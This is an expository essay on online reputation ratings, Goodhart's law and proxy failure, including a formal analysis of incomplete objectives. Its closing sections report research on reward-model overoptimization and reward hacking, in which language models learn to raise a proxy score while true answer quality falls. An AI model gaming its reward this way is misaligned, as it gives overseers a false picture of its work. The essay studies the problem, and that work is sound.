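The guarantee has two weaknesses. It concerns only the seller's profit, so a buyer who pays less than the limit can still lose everything she paid, and only the reimbursement fund would compensate her. The seller has also already paid the fees when he decides whether to send the goods. If his limit is $50 and he has just received $50, he is better off keeping both the money and the goods, whether or not he ever paid fees. The limit removes the profit from building a reputation to cheat, but it may not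 stop a previously honest seller from cheating.

The limit would also restrict honest sellers. At the same fee rate, a seller with no deposit or other verified costs would need $20,000 of successful sales before offering a single $1,000 camera within the limit. Swaminathan and colleagues recognised that guarding against the worst case could discourage trade, so they also proposed showing buyers an estimated probability of trouble when a seller exceeds the limit. In their data, sellers whose pending sales exceeded the limit by about $30,000 received negative feedback more than ten times as often as those who exceeded it by less than $1,000. But they had little data above $10,000, and negative feedback is only a proxy for fraud.

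### Buyers who leave no rating

Many buyers never leave a rating. According to Tadelis, about 65 per cent of eBay's buyers left feedback in 2016, down from more than 80 per cent in the site's early days. Resnick and Zeckhauser found a lower rate in data from 1999, though still more than half.

eBay's percentage ignores silent buyers, which is reasonable if they are about as satisfied as the buyers who leave ratings. Tadelis notes that the Chinese marketplace Taobao makes a more generous assumption. If a seller rates a buyer positively and the buyer does not respond, Taobao automatically records a positive rating for the seller.

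Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) discusses research by Tadelis and Chris Nosko on how unhappy buyers may leave the platform without rating anyone. When that happens, the bad seller's score doesn't change, but every other seller loses a potential customer. Nosko and Tadelis therefore measured positive ratings as a share of all sales, including those with no rating.

Whether a score counts buyers who leave no rating can reverse the order of two sellers. In an invented example, sellers D and E each make 100 sales. D receives 80 positive ratings and one negative, and 19 buyers leave no rating. E receives 50 positive ratings and no negatives, and 50 buyers leave no rating.

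| Treatment of silent buyers | Seller D | Seller E |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as eBay does | 98.8% | 100% |
| Count them as positive, as Taobao does | 99% | 100% |
| Count positive ratings as a share of all sales | 80% | 50% |

Which seller should rank higher depends on what share of silent buyers were unhappy. If that share is the same for both sellers, E has more unhappy customers than D once the share exceeds one in 31, or about 3 per cent. A platform could estimate the share by asking a random sample of silent buyers, though it may differ between sellers. Counting every silent buyer against the seller is unfair to sellers whose customers are simply busy, and it gives sellers a reason to pester people for ratings.

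### Retaliation

Some unhappy buyers may have avoided negative ratings because they feared getting one back. In the 1999 data, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that ratings were almost always positive, and only about 1 per cent of those sellers received were negative. They also found that the ratings buyers and sellers gave each other were highly correlated, which they took as a sign that people return favours and retaliate.

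The economists Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied this problem and possible remedies, such as hiding both ratings until each side has submitted one. Since 2008, eBay has instead allowed sellers to leave buyers only a positive rating or none.

eBay also introduced rules meant to stop people from padding their scores. Dini and Spagnolo (2009), in *Buying reputation on eBay*, tested these with field experiments and found that they could still buy cheap positive ratings. They concluded that eBay's changes had made its feedback more reliable against retaliation but less reliable against purchased ratings.

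### Why ratings drift upward

Preventing retaliation doesn't necessarily make ratings honest. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers and workers cannot see each other's ratings until both have submitted them or a 14-day deadline has passed. Yet the share of perfect five-star ratings rose from 33 to 85 per cent in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data on.

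Better workers or a better website could explain the increase, so the researchers used employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more favourable, but the stars had risen much faster. The researchers estimated that more than half of the increase came from lower standards. Employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. If employers also became more generous in their comments, the method underestimates how far standards fell.

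The platform had also begun asking employers for a private rating, which neither the worker nor future employers could see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per cent gave that worker at least four stars in public. Average private ratings fell over this period, while public ratings of the same jobs rose.

Ten months later, the platform started publishing each worker's average private rating. It updated the averages in batches so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private ratings immediately began to rise, though the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers probably didn't want to harm workers' chances of finding other jobs. Fear of an angry worker explains the rise poorly, because employers remained anonymous.

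This can also explain why ratings keep rising. A four-star rating does little harm when many workers have four stars, but it makes a worker look bad once nearly everyone has five, so a kind employer gives five. Four-star ratings then become rarer and even more damaging. Filippas and colleagues see a conflict between making ratings matter and keeping them informative, and they leave open whether any design can avoid it.

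High averages also make small differences hard to interpret. Filippas and colleagues cite data from Nosko and Tadelis in which the median eBay seller had 100 per cent positive feedback and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21 per cent. A buyer might think 98 per cent is excellent, but it would put a seller in the bottom tenth. Ride-hailing ratings are similarly bunched at the top. Nearly 90 per cent of trips with Uber's standard service in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars.

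### How crude ratings support trade

Even with these faults, ratings helped solve a serious problem, which Tadelis illustrates with a simple game. A buyer values an item at $25 and must send $15 before the seller ships it, which costs the seller $5. The buyer gains $10 if the seller is honest and loses $15 if he keeps the money. If p is the probability that the seller is honest, a risk-neutral buyer should pay only if

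10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0,

so p must be at least 60 per cent. If buyers trust sellers less than this, no trade takes place, even though an honest sale would benefit both sides.

Now suppose there will be another sale next month, and the buyer will know what happened in the first. A dishonest seller who cheats immediately gets $15 and no second sale. If he sends the first item, he makes $10 now and can take $15 next month. With δ as the value today of a dollar next month, behaving honestly at first is better for him if

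10 + 15δ > 15,

or whenever δ is above one-third. The buyer can also afford to be less trusting, because one honest sale may lead to another. Even if she expects every dishonest seller to cheat at the first opportunity, she should take the risk if p is at least 15/(25 + 10δ). For a very patient buyer, that is about 43 per cent. The same reasoning applies when the second buyer is a different person who can see the first buyer's rating. For this purpose the rating can be crude, as long as it shows whether the seller cheated.

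Evidence from eBay suggests that buyers value a good record. Experienced sellers may also have better photographs and descriptions, so comparing their prices with those of new sellers can be misleading. Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by working with an established postcard dealer, John Swanson. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under a new identity. Buyers were willing to pay more under his established name, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price. In a second experiment, one or two negative ratings did not affect what buyers would pay relatively new sellers.

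Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales were growing by 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8 per cent after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. The study was observational, so whatever caused the complaint may also have reduced sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. That could happen because failing businesses give poor service, or because some sellers cheat once they no longer need their reputation.

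The way eBay displayed its ratings may explain part of the difference between these results. During the postcard experiment, its auction pages showed only the feedback score, in which one or two negatives are easy to miss. eBay added the percentage of positive ratings in 2003. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

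Ratings can also help buyers predict how a seller will behave. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers' past ratings predicted their future performance, although eBay's feedback score was far from the best way to summarise them. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and calculated that, after 25 transactions, buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95 per cent of the time. This strongly supports even a simple rating, provided the seller behaves the same way in the next sale.

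A seller who is honest on small sales may cheat on a much larger one. In Tadelis's game, cheating on the first sale saves the seller $5 in shipping and costs him $15 next month. If the first item is instead a camera that would cost him $800 to supply, cheating saves him $800, and the $15 he would lose next month won't keep him honest. An escrow service, which holds the buyer's payment until she accepts the goods, would remove the temptation whatever the price. Resnick and colleagues noted that such services were available at the time but seldom used.

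## Goodhart's law and the ways a proxy fails

When eBay sellers bought penny ratings and employers gave nearly every worker five stars, the ratings became a worse guide to the people they described. Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for such cases, but its best-known versions come from three writers who made different claims.

### Three versions of the law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control. Suppose a country's money supply and prices have risen together for decades. If the central bank restricts the money supply to hold down prices, the two may stop moving together because banks and borrowers have found other ways to lend and pay. Goodhart was describing the failure of a relationship that people had relied on for prediction, which can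 happen without anyone cheating and without the policy doing harm.

In versions of an argument that go back to 1969, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt the indicator and distort the activity it is meant to measure. Goodhart's remark covers only the damage to the indicator. Campbell accepted test marks as useful signs of achievement under normal teaching, but thought that making them the goal of teaching would spoil both the marks and the teaching.

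Most people now quote the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in a 1997 paper on British universities, drawing on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability. Her version applies to any measure and drops Goodhart's cautious "tend to". She worried that the more everyone expects a good exam result, the less the result distinguishes between students, which can happen without drilling or fraud. Taken literally, her sentence is too strong. eBay sellers had good reason to pursue high ratings, yet their past ratings still helped predict their behavior.

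### Selecting for luck

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways pursuing a proxy can weaken its connection with the target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* failure needs no reaction from anyone. An imperfect score is partly the target and partly noise, so an option with a very high score has probably had good luck as well as being good. Suppose that

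score = target + noise,

where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the target. If both follow bell curves, then

expected target above average = score above average × V(target) / [V(target) + V(noise)],

where V is variance. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a school that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value only 2 points above average. Luck accounts for the other 2 points. It cancels out across all the schools, but not across the ones that somebody picked for their high scores.

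Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking basketball players by height. Taller people tend to be better players, but a team picked this way will be less exceptional in skill than in height.

Searching more options widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value. If the target and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the best score among 10 options is typically about 2.2 above average, and the best among 1,000 is about 4.6. The expected true values are half as large, at 1.1 and 2.3. The wider search doubles the gap, but it is still worthwhile because it also doubles the expected true value. Manheim and Garrabrant think these effects matter especially for artificial intelligence because it can optimize a proxy so much more powerfully.

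In regressional failure, the gap between the proxy and the target is unavoidable, but an official who knows the variances can predict it and discount the scores. Discounting leaves the order unchanged if all the scores are equally noisy, but can reverse it if some are noisier than others. Suppose the noise in a small school's score has three times the variance of the target, while the noise in a large school's score has the same variance as the target. If the small school scores 6 points above average, its expected true value is only 1.5 points above average. If the large school scores 4 points above average, its expected true value is 2 points above average, so it ranks higher after discounting.

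El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing a score ever higher depends on how often the score and the target differ by a very large amount. They call it the weak Goodhart's law when raising the score further does nothing for the target, and the strong Goodhart's law when it harms the target.

Suppose a district's marks are accurate except that a clerical error adds 60 marks to one school in a hundred, and that schools' true averages have a standard deviation of 10. A school 20 marks above average is almost certainly as good as it looks, but one 60 marks above average is almost certainly an ordinary school whose marks are wrong. A parent who picked the top school on the list would do much worse than one who picked a school some way down.

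### Extremes, interventions and opponents

In *extremal* failure, the relationship between proxy and target changes at extreme values. Height helps a basketball player within the usual range, but someone close to nine feet tall probably has a growth disorder that makes running difficult.

Sometimes a proxy fails because it relies on a rule that fits ordinary cases but is too simple. Suppose that *h* hours of homework a week add 4*h* − 0.2*h*² points to learning. Among schools that set up to three hours, this looks almost like a straight line, worth about 3.4 points an hour. A head teacher who trusted the line would expect 20 hours to add 68 points, but 20 hours would add nothing, and the best amount is 10 hours. In other cases the measure itself stops working. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limit, so the highest readings go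 with more damage than the pattern at lower readings would suggest.

*Causal* failure happens when the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, even if she understood that link perfectly. A company that chooses a site by its wind speed and then builds many windmills there may slow the wind. Learning raises pupils' marks by improving the answers they write. If a teacher makes a class memorise model answers, or simply alters the marks, the marks go up without any more learning and no longer show who has learned what.

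*Adversarial* failure involves someone with different aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The eBay sellers who bought their reputations also supplied what the system counted.

An opponent can exploit a proxy even if the decision-maker offers no reward. Suppose a district adopts whatever textbooks its highest-scoring schools use. A publisher that knows this could give its books to schools in rich neighbourhoods, which tend to score well whichever books they use. The scores would still be accurate, but the district would choose the publisher's books because of the pupils' family incomes.

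### The Hanoi rat bounty

John and colleagues propose a single account of such failures in brains, animals and governments. A *regulator* has a *goal* and rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. In one of their examples, French colonial officials in Hanoi in 1902 feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The government was the regulator, fewer rats was its goal, the catchers were the agents, and the number of dead rats was the proxy.

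Deliveries grew exponentially over the following months, but the number of rats underground seemed no lower. When the heaps of bodies became a nuisance, officials began paying for tails instead, offering anyone in the city one cent per tail. Residents brought in thousands. Soon people noticed living rats without tails, which catchers may have spared to let them breed. Other residents farmed rats for their tails. When the government ended the scheme, people released their worthless rats and the population surged.

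Paying for tails instead of bodies made matters worse. A bounty on bodies could also tempt people to breed rats, but each payment still meant one dead rat. Once officials accepted tails, a catcher could earn the same cent by killing a rat, by cutting off its tail and letting it go, or by breeding one. Only killing helped the government, and it also reduced the catcher's future supply.

John and colleagues suggest that complex systems are more prone to failure because they offer more shortcuts that raise the proxy without serving the goal, but they describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. The Hanoi scheme was quite simple, so one shortcut may be enough to make a proxy fail.

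### Why failure is often partial

By "proxy failure" John and colleagues mean that the proxy and the goal diverge, which need not mean that the proxy becomes useless. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, represents the degree of divergence as an angle between proxy and goal. A unit of effort aimed purely at the proxy adds the cosine of that angle to the goal:

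- At 60 degrees it adds half a unit. Teaching nothing but the test might still do pupils some good.
- At 90 degrees it adds nothing, much like cutting off a rat's tail and releasing it.
- At 120 degrees it takes away half a unit, much like breeding rats.

People can therefore game a proxy completely and still do some good. Braganza, one of John's co-authors, also simulated people competing on a proxy and found that they tended to settle at a stable level of corruption, which depended on the angle and on how much they valued doing their jobs well for its own sake. The angle is much harder to measure in a real institution. Braganza acknowledges that much of the evidence for corruption comes from interviews, editorials and surveys, because the neglected parts of a goal are usually the hardest to count.

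A direct causal link to the goal can limit the damage by making a proxy hard to fake. The damage is also limited when a proxy becomes inflated but stays informative. For example, if every school's average rises by ten marks, the schools' ranking does not change.

A regulator may also suffer for using a bad proxy. John and colleagues imagine a sales department that judges its staff by the number of calls they make. The staff keep their calls short, sales fall, and a company that ignores the problem may go bankrupt. Without the threat of bankruptcy, proxy failure can last much longer. In an apocryphal story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got millions of flimsy ones, then rewarded it for weight and got a single enormous nail. But market pressure keeps a company's measures in line only with profit, which can rise while pollution harms people who are neither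 buyers nor sellers.

Employers can also reduce the stakes. In economic models, the best reward for a proxy gets smaller as the proxy becomes easier to distort. John and colleagues think this explains why so many companies pay fixed wages. They mention a company that paid by the keystroke, where typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

A poor proxy can stay in use because any institution that abandons it alone puts itself at a disadvantage. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, other universities didn't follow. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

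### Objections to a general account

Fernández-Dols (2024) argues in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* that a goal can be too abstract for a proxy to succeed or fail at it, which is the objection raised earlier about education. He adds that a proxy's apparent success depends on a society's willingness to keep up the illusion that it is reaching its goal. This cannot be true of every proxy, because the Hanoi bounty failed to achieve the concrete goal of having fewer rats.

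John and colleagues accept that goals such as scientific progress are hard to define. But Braganza points out that a large body of irreproducible research may not serve science, even if it is hard to say what does. Fernández-Dols is more convincing about why bad measures last. Hanoi's scheme would have looked very successful if officials had judged it only by the number of rat tails.

Critics also object that words such as "agent" and "goal" are misleading in biology. John and colleagues describe how mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved to produce a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Over many generations, embryos produced more of it and mothers came to require more. John and colleagues call this "hacking", which critics find odd in a theory meant to work without intentions. They would rather describe two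 control systems that adjust to each other through a signal. They also point out that whether something counts as a failure depends on the point of view. Addiction, for example, harms the addict, even though the brain's dopamine system may be working normally.

John and colleagues defend human terms as a convenient shorthand, and they tie every claim of failure to the goal of a particular regulator. This answer works for the mechanism, since one can describe the embryo's case purely in terms of which genes spread, but it leaves open which goal to use. A peahen that picks a mate with a large tail may have sons that other peahens find attractive, even if the tail is no sign of health. Her choice fails if the goal is healthy offspring but succeeds if the goal is many descendants. Some biologists deny that this kind of sexual selection is a proxy failure.

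*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the harm from proxy failure. In the brain, separate circuits promote eating, drinking and mating, and each of these is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness. These proxies serve fitness better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction.

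Averaging several measures can reduce regressional failure if they don't all share the same noise. Suppose a district averages four measures, each with noise variance equal to the variance of the true value. If the noise in each is independent, the formula for regressional failure gives a school that scores 4 points above average an expected true value 3.2 points above average, compared with 2 for a single measure. If the same noise affects all four, the figure is still 2. Changing the tests from year to year would also make drilling past papers less useful.

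Kurth-Nelson and colleagues rely mainly on analogies between brains, societies and evolution, so their argument is more a promising idea than a tested remedy. They also repeat a claim that pursuing a proxy too efficiently reliably does harm, but in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result this depends on the noise. Several proxies will also often conflict. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues compare the part of the brain that settles such conflicts to a parliament, but a school district would have to settle them by choosing weights, and schools could then aim at the weighted score.

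### How omission differs

Leaving out a dimension of the target is a separate fault from the four mechanisms above. Suppose the target is the sum of learning and attendance, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One district measures the whole target, but with random noise whose variance equals the target's. Another measures learning perfectly and ignores attendance. Both scores have a correlation of about 0.71 with the target, but the first district's errors are random, while the second district's come from missing differences in attendance.

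| | Complete but noisy score | Accurate score that omits attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected target for a school that scores 4 above average | 2 above average | 4 above average |
| Effect of repeating the measurement and averaging | Reduces the error | None |

The school with the high noisy score has probably been lucky, so it tends to do worse on the target than its score suggests. The school with the high learning score has ordinary attendance on average, so it is as far above average on the target as its score suggests. But choosing by the learning score misses schools whose better attendance would more than make up for slightly lower marks. More testing would not reveal these schools, and, as with the parent who chose school A, the score can mislead even if nobody responds to it.

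The bonus for high marks lowered attendance at school C and made its marks misleading. Adding attendance to the formula would reveal only the drop in attendance, and an unannounced outside test would reveal only the misleading marks.

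## When maximising an incomplete score makes things worse

School C's attendance fell by five points when the district started paying for marks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how far a fall like this can go if the pressure to raise marks never stops. The paper is about a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete goal, but its mathematics applies equally well to a school district.

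### Why omitted dimensions fall to their minimum

They describe the state of the world as a list of numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), one for each dimension of the target, and make four assumptions:

- Each dimension has a lower bound, so sᵢ ≥ bᵢ. Attendance, for instance, can't go below zero.
- Resources are limited. A cost function c(s) rises with every dimension, and only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are affordable.
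- *True utility*, u(s), is how good the state is on the whole target. It also rises with every dimension.
- The proxy, û(s), rises with each dimension it includes but leaves out at least one.

All three functions are continuous, so a small change in the state changes their values only slightly. Someone then changes the state gradually, within the limits, until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state settles, every omitted dimension settles at its lower bound.

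Suppose a school with a fixed budget tries only to maximise marks. As long as attendance is above zero, the school can spend slightly less on attendance without lowering marks, and use the money saved to raise them. Its marks can therefore be the highest it can afford only when attendance is zero. By the same reasoning, maximising a score pushes every dimension it omits to its lower bound.

The argument does not use true utility, so the result is the same however much the omitted dimension matters. Neth points out that the result also covers proxies that are not part of the target but are correlated with it. If only x matters and the score is y, maximising y drives x to its minimum, even if x and y used to rise and fall together.

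The gambler who maximises expected wealth gives up safety in much this way. Schools fit the model less well. In the model, lowering one dimension always leaves room to raise another, but pupils who never attend learn very little, so beyond some point a school can't raise its marks by neglecting attendance. Attendance would therefore stop falling well above zero. The theorem also describes only where the process ends, and a district may change its policy long before then.

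### A worked example

Neth illustrates the theorem with two dimensions, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither dimension can fall below 0, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of happiness or beauty therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. Dividing the resources equally is best. This gives 2^x = 10, so happiness and beauty are each about 3.32, and true utility is 6.64.

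Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising it drives y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so happiness and true utility are both about 4.25. That is a loss of more than a quarter for someone who started at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4. The next table follows a person who starts at (2, 2), raises happiness as far as she can without reducing beauty, and then gives up beauty to raise happiness further.

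| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The first step requires no sacrifice, because she is using spare resources. After that she gives up beauty for happiness, and she gains less happiness for each further unit of beauty, down to only 0.08 units for the last. She ends up better off than when she started, but she would have done far better to stop at (4, 2).

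### When the minimum is a bad place to end up

It is sometimes best to drive an omitted dimension to its minimum. In the earlier case of five units of resources (x + y ≤ 5, with true utility x + 2y and proxy y), putting all five units into y minimises x and maximises true utility. A theory of proxy failure therefore needs a further condition to distinguish this case from the one with happiness and beauty.

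Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the states that reach at least that level within the available resources form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower bounds. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below that level of utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to hold when each further gain in a dimension adds less utility, or uses more resources, than the one before.

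They prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted dimension can fall far enough. For example, if beauty could fall to −1, maximising happiness would leave true utility at 3.29, so even the person who started at (2, 2) would end up worse off. If beauty could fall to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7.

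Neth objects to Compactness on two grounds. First, it shows what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, but real ones may not be. If beauty can't fall below 0, Compactness holds for the person at (2, 2), yet she gains. Second, it excludes any utility function with a floor, and proxy failure surely doesn't require that things could get infinitely bad. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks every state just as x + y does, and maximising happiness does the same kind of damage. But Compactness fails, because every feasible state has a true utility above 0, however little beauty it contains.

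He suggests two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every available state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted dimension is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted dimension is above its lower bound now, and every available state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy puts all omitted dimensions at their lower bounds, so Minimal Balance implies that the result is worse than the best available state, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than doing nothing. The table shows tests of all three conditions. Its last row is another of his cases, in which the omitted dimension x is expensive and counts for only half as much as y.

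| Case | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Effect of maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty, from (3, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 |
| Happiness and beauty, from (2, 2) | Yes | Yes | No | Rises from 4 to 4.25, but the best is 6.64 |
| Same as the first row, with utility between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes | True utility falls |
| x + y ≤ 5, utility x + 2y, proxy y | No | No | No | Reaches the best state |
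| 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, utility x + 2y, proxy y | Yes | No | No | Reaches the best state |

Compactness gives the wrong impression in the third and fifth rows, while the two balance conditions match the outcome in every row. The balance conditions also assume less about true utility. Compactness depends on how much better one state is than another, but Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, and Minimal Balance only on which are best. Someone who doubts that education has a numerical value can still use Actual Balance if they accept that some schools are better than others.

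To support Minimal Balance, Neth compares the dimensions to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would give something to at least one person absent from the talks. This is persuasive if at least one absent person has a strong claim, but in the table's last row the omitted dimension has a weak one and rightly gets nothing. He defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so we should hesitate to change it radically when we can't measure everything that matters.

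Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem already puts the omitted dimensions at their minimum, and the condition adds only that the minimum of one of them is worse than the present. The condition is useful because people can often judge this without a formula. No rise in marks could make up for a school that nobody attends, so a district should expect harm if it could push marks to their limit at the expense of attendance. The condition can't be used to judge smaller changes, such as a fall in attendance from 93 to 88 per cent.

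### How much a proxy loses

To measure the damage, Neth defines two quantities. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state that maximises the proxy. Then

ideal proxy loss = highest available true utility − u(s*)

actual proxy loss = u(s₀) − u(s*).

With happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, from any starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2). If several states tie for the highest proxy score, he suggests using the one with the lowest true utility.

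By his earlier rule, finding and pursuing the target is better than maximising the proxy if doing so reduces utility by no more than the ideal loss. That rule leaves out the option of doing nothing. Suppose finding and pursuing the target reduces utility by 1. Starting from (3, 3), she ends up with 5.64, which is better than the 4.25 from maximising the proxy but worse than the 6 she already has. Knowing the target is worth at most 0.64 from that starting point. From (2, 2), it's worth the full 2.40, because maximising the proxy is the next best option.

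Calculating these losses exactly requires knowing the true utility function. A district can still make a rough comparison, for example by estimating how much worse its schools could get before an inspection would have been worth the money.

### Experiments with a known target

In machine learning, researchers can choose a target, measure it directly, and watch how it changes as a program maximises a proxy. Developers often improve a chatbot by training a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, as a proxy for people's judgments. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

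Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the classic experiment. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model as the target and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one version, the chatbot wrote n answers to each question and the researchers kept the one that the small model scored highest. As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

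gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They fitted the formula to results for n up to 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to 60,000. More training data and larger proxy models led to better gold scores.

Selecting for luck can't fully explain the fall. When the target and the noise both follow bell curves, luck shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold score requires a different kind of noise or another mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods that train the chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The pattern remained after correcting for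 answer length.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a score much like a composite index. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the score was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

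On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score for the same answers rose to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score dropped from 67.5 per cent to about 46. Many criteria were general, such as being well organised, which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a tidy summary. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions, but Yang and colleagues admit that the stronger judge's own errors might have changed as the answers did.

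In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model on legal reasoning raised its proxy reward but lowered its accuracy on 320 test cases by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 cases wrong that it had got right before, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a family of methods, including picking the best of n answers, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It may only rise, only fall, rise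 and then fall, or fall and then rise. A few early results are therefore a poor guide to what further optimisation will do.

### Consistent preferences

One possible response is to avoid writing down any utility function. Perhaps a decision-maker should only make sure that her preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, which guarantee that some utility function represents them.

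Neth replies that consistency is far too weak a requirement. A district that always prefers the school with higher marks is consistent, and so is any other decision-maker who maximises a proxy. An AI system could meet all the conditions and still do terrible harm. Telling it to learn and follow our preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because learning someone's preferences is about as hard as learning her utility function. His argument is convincing for people who set goals for others. Someone choosing for herself may get more help from consistency, because a conflict between two of her choices can show her that she has left something out.

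### Protecting or changing the dimensions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what other remedies could achieve in an ideal case. They imagine a company that recommends content online and cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The starting figures below are invented, and none of the four can fall below zero.

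| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Maximise revenue + engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Same, holding diversity and well-being fixed | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6 | 7 | 18.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Including more dimensions in the proxy helps, but may not be enough. A proxy that added up three of the four dimensions would lead to a true utility of 17.3, still below the starting point. If the company can hold the omitted dimensions fixed, every gain in the proxy also raises true utility. The gain in the table is small because most of the resources stay with diversity and well-being. A bigger problem than the small gain is that the company must protect things it may have no way to measure.

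To reach the best state, it would have to change the proxy as it went. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a dimension as

(∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ),

which is how much true utility a little more spending on it would buy. The company should build a proxy from the dimensions with the highest and lowest sensitivity, maximise it while holding the others fixed, and then repeat. In this example, the scarcest dimension always has the highest sensitivity. The company would start by trading well-being for revenue until both reached 5.2, which raises true utility to 19.5. Trading diversity for engagement would bring it to 19.97, and further rounds would bring it as close to 20 as the company liked.

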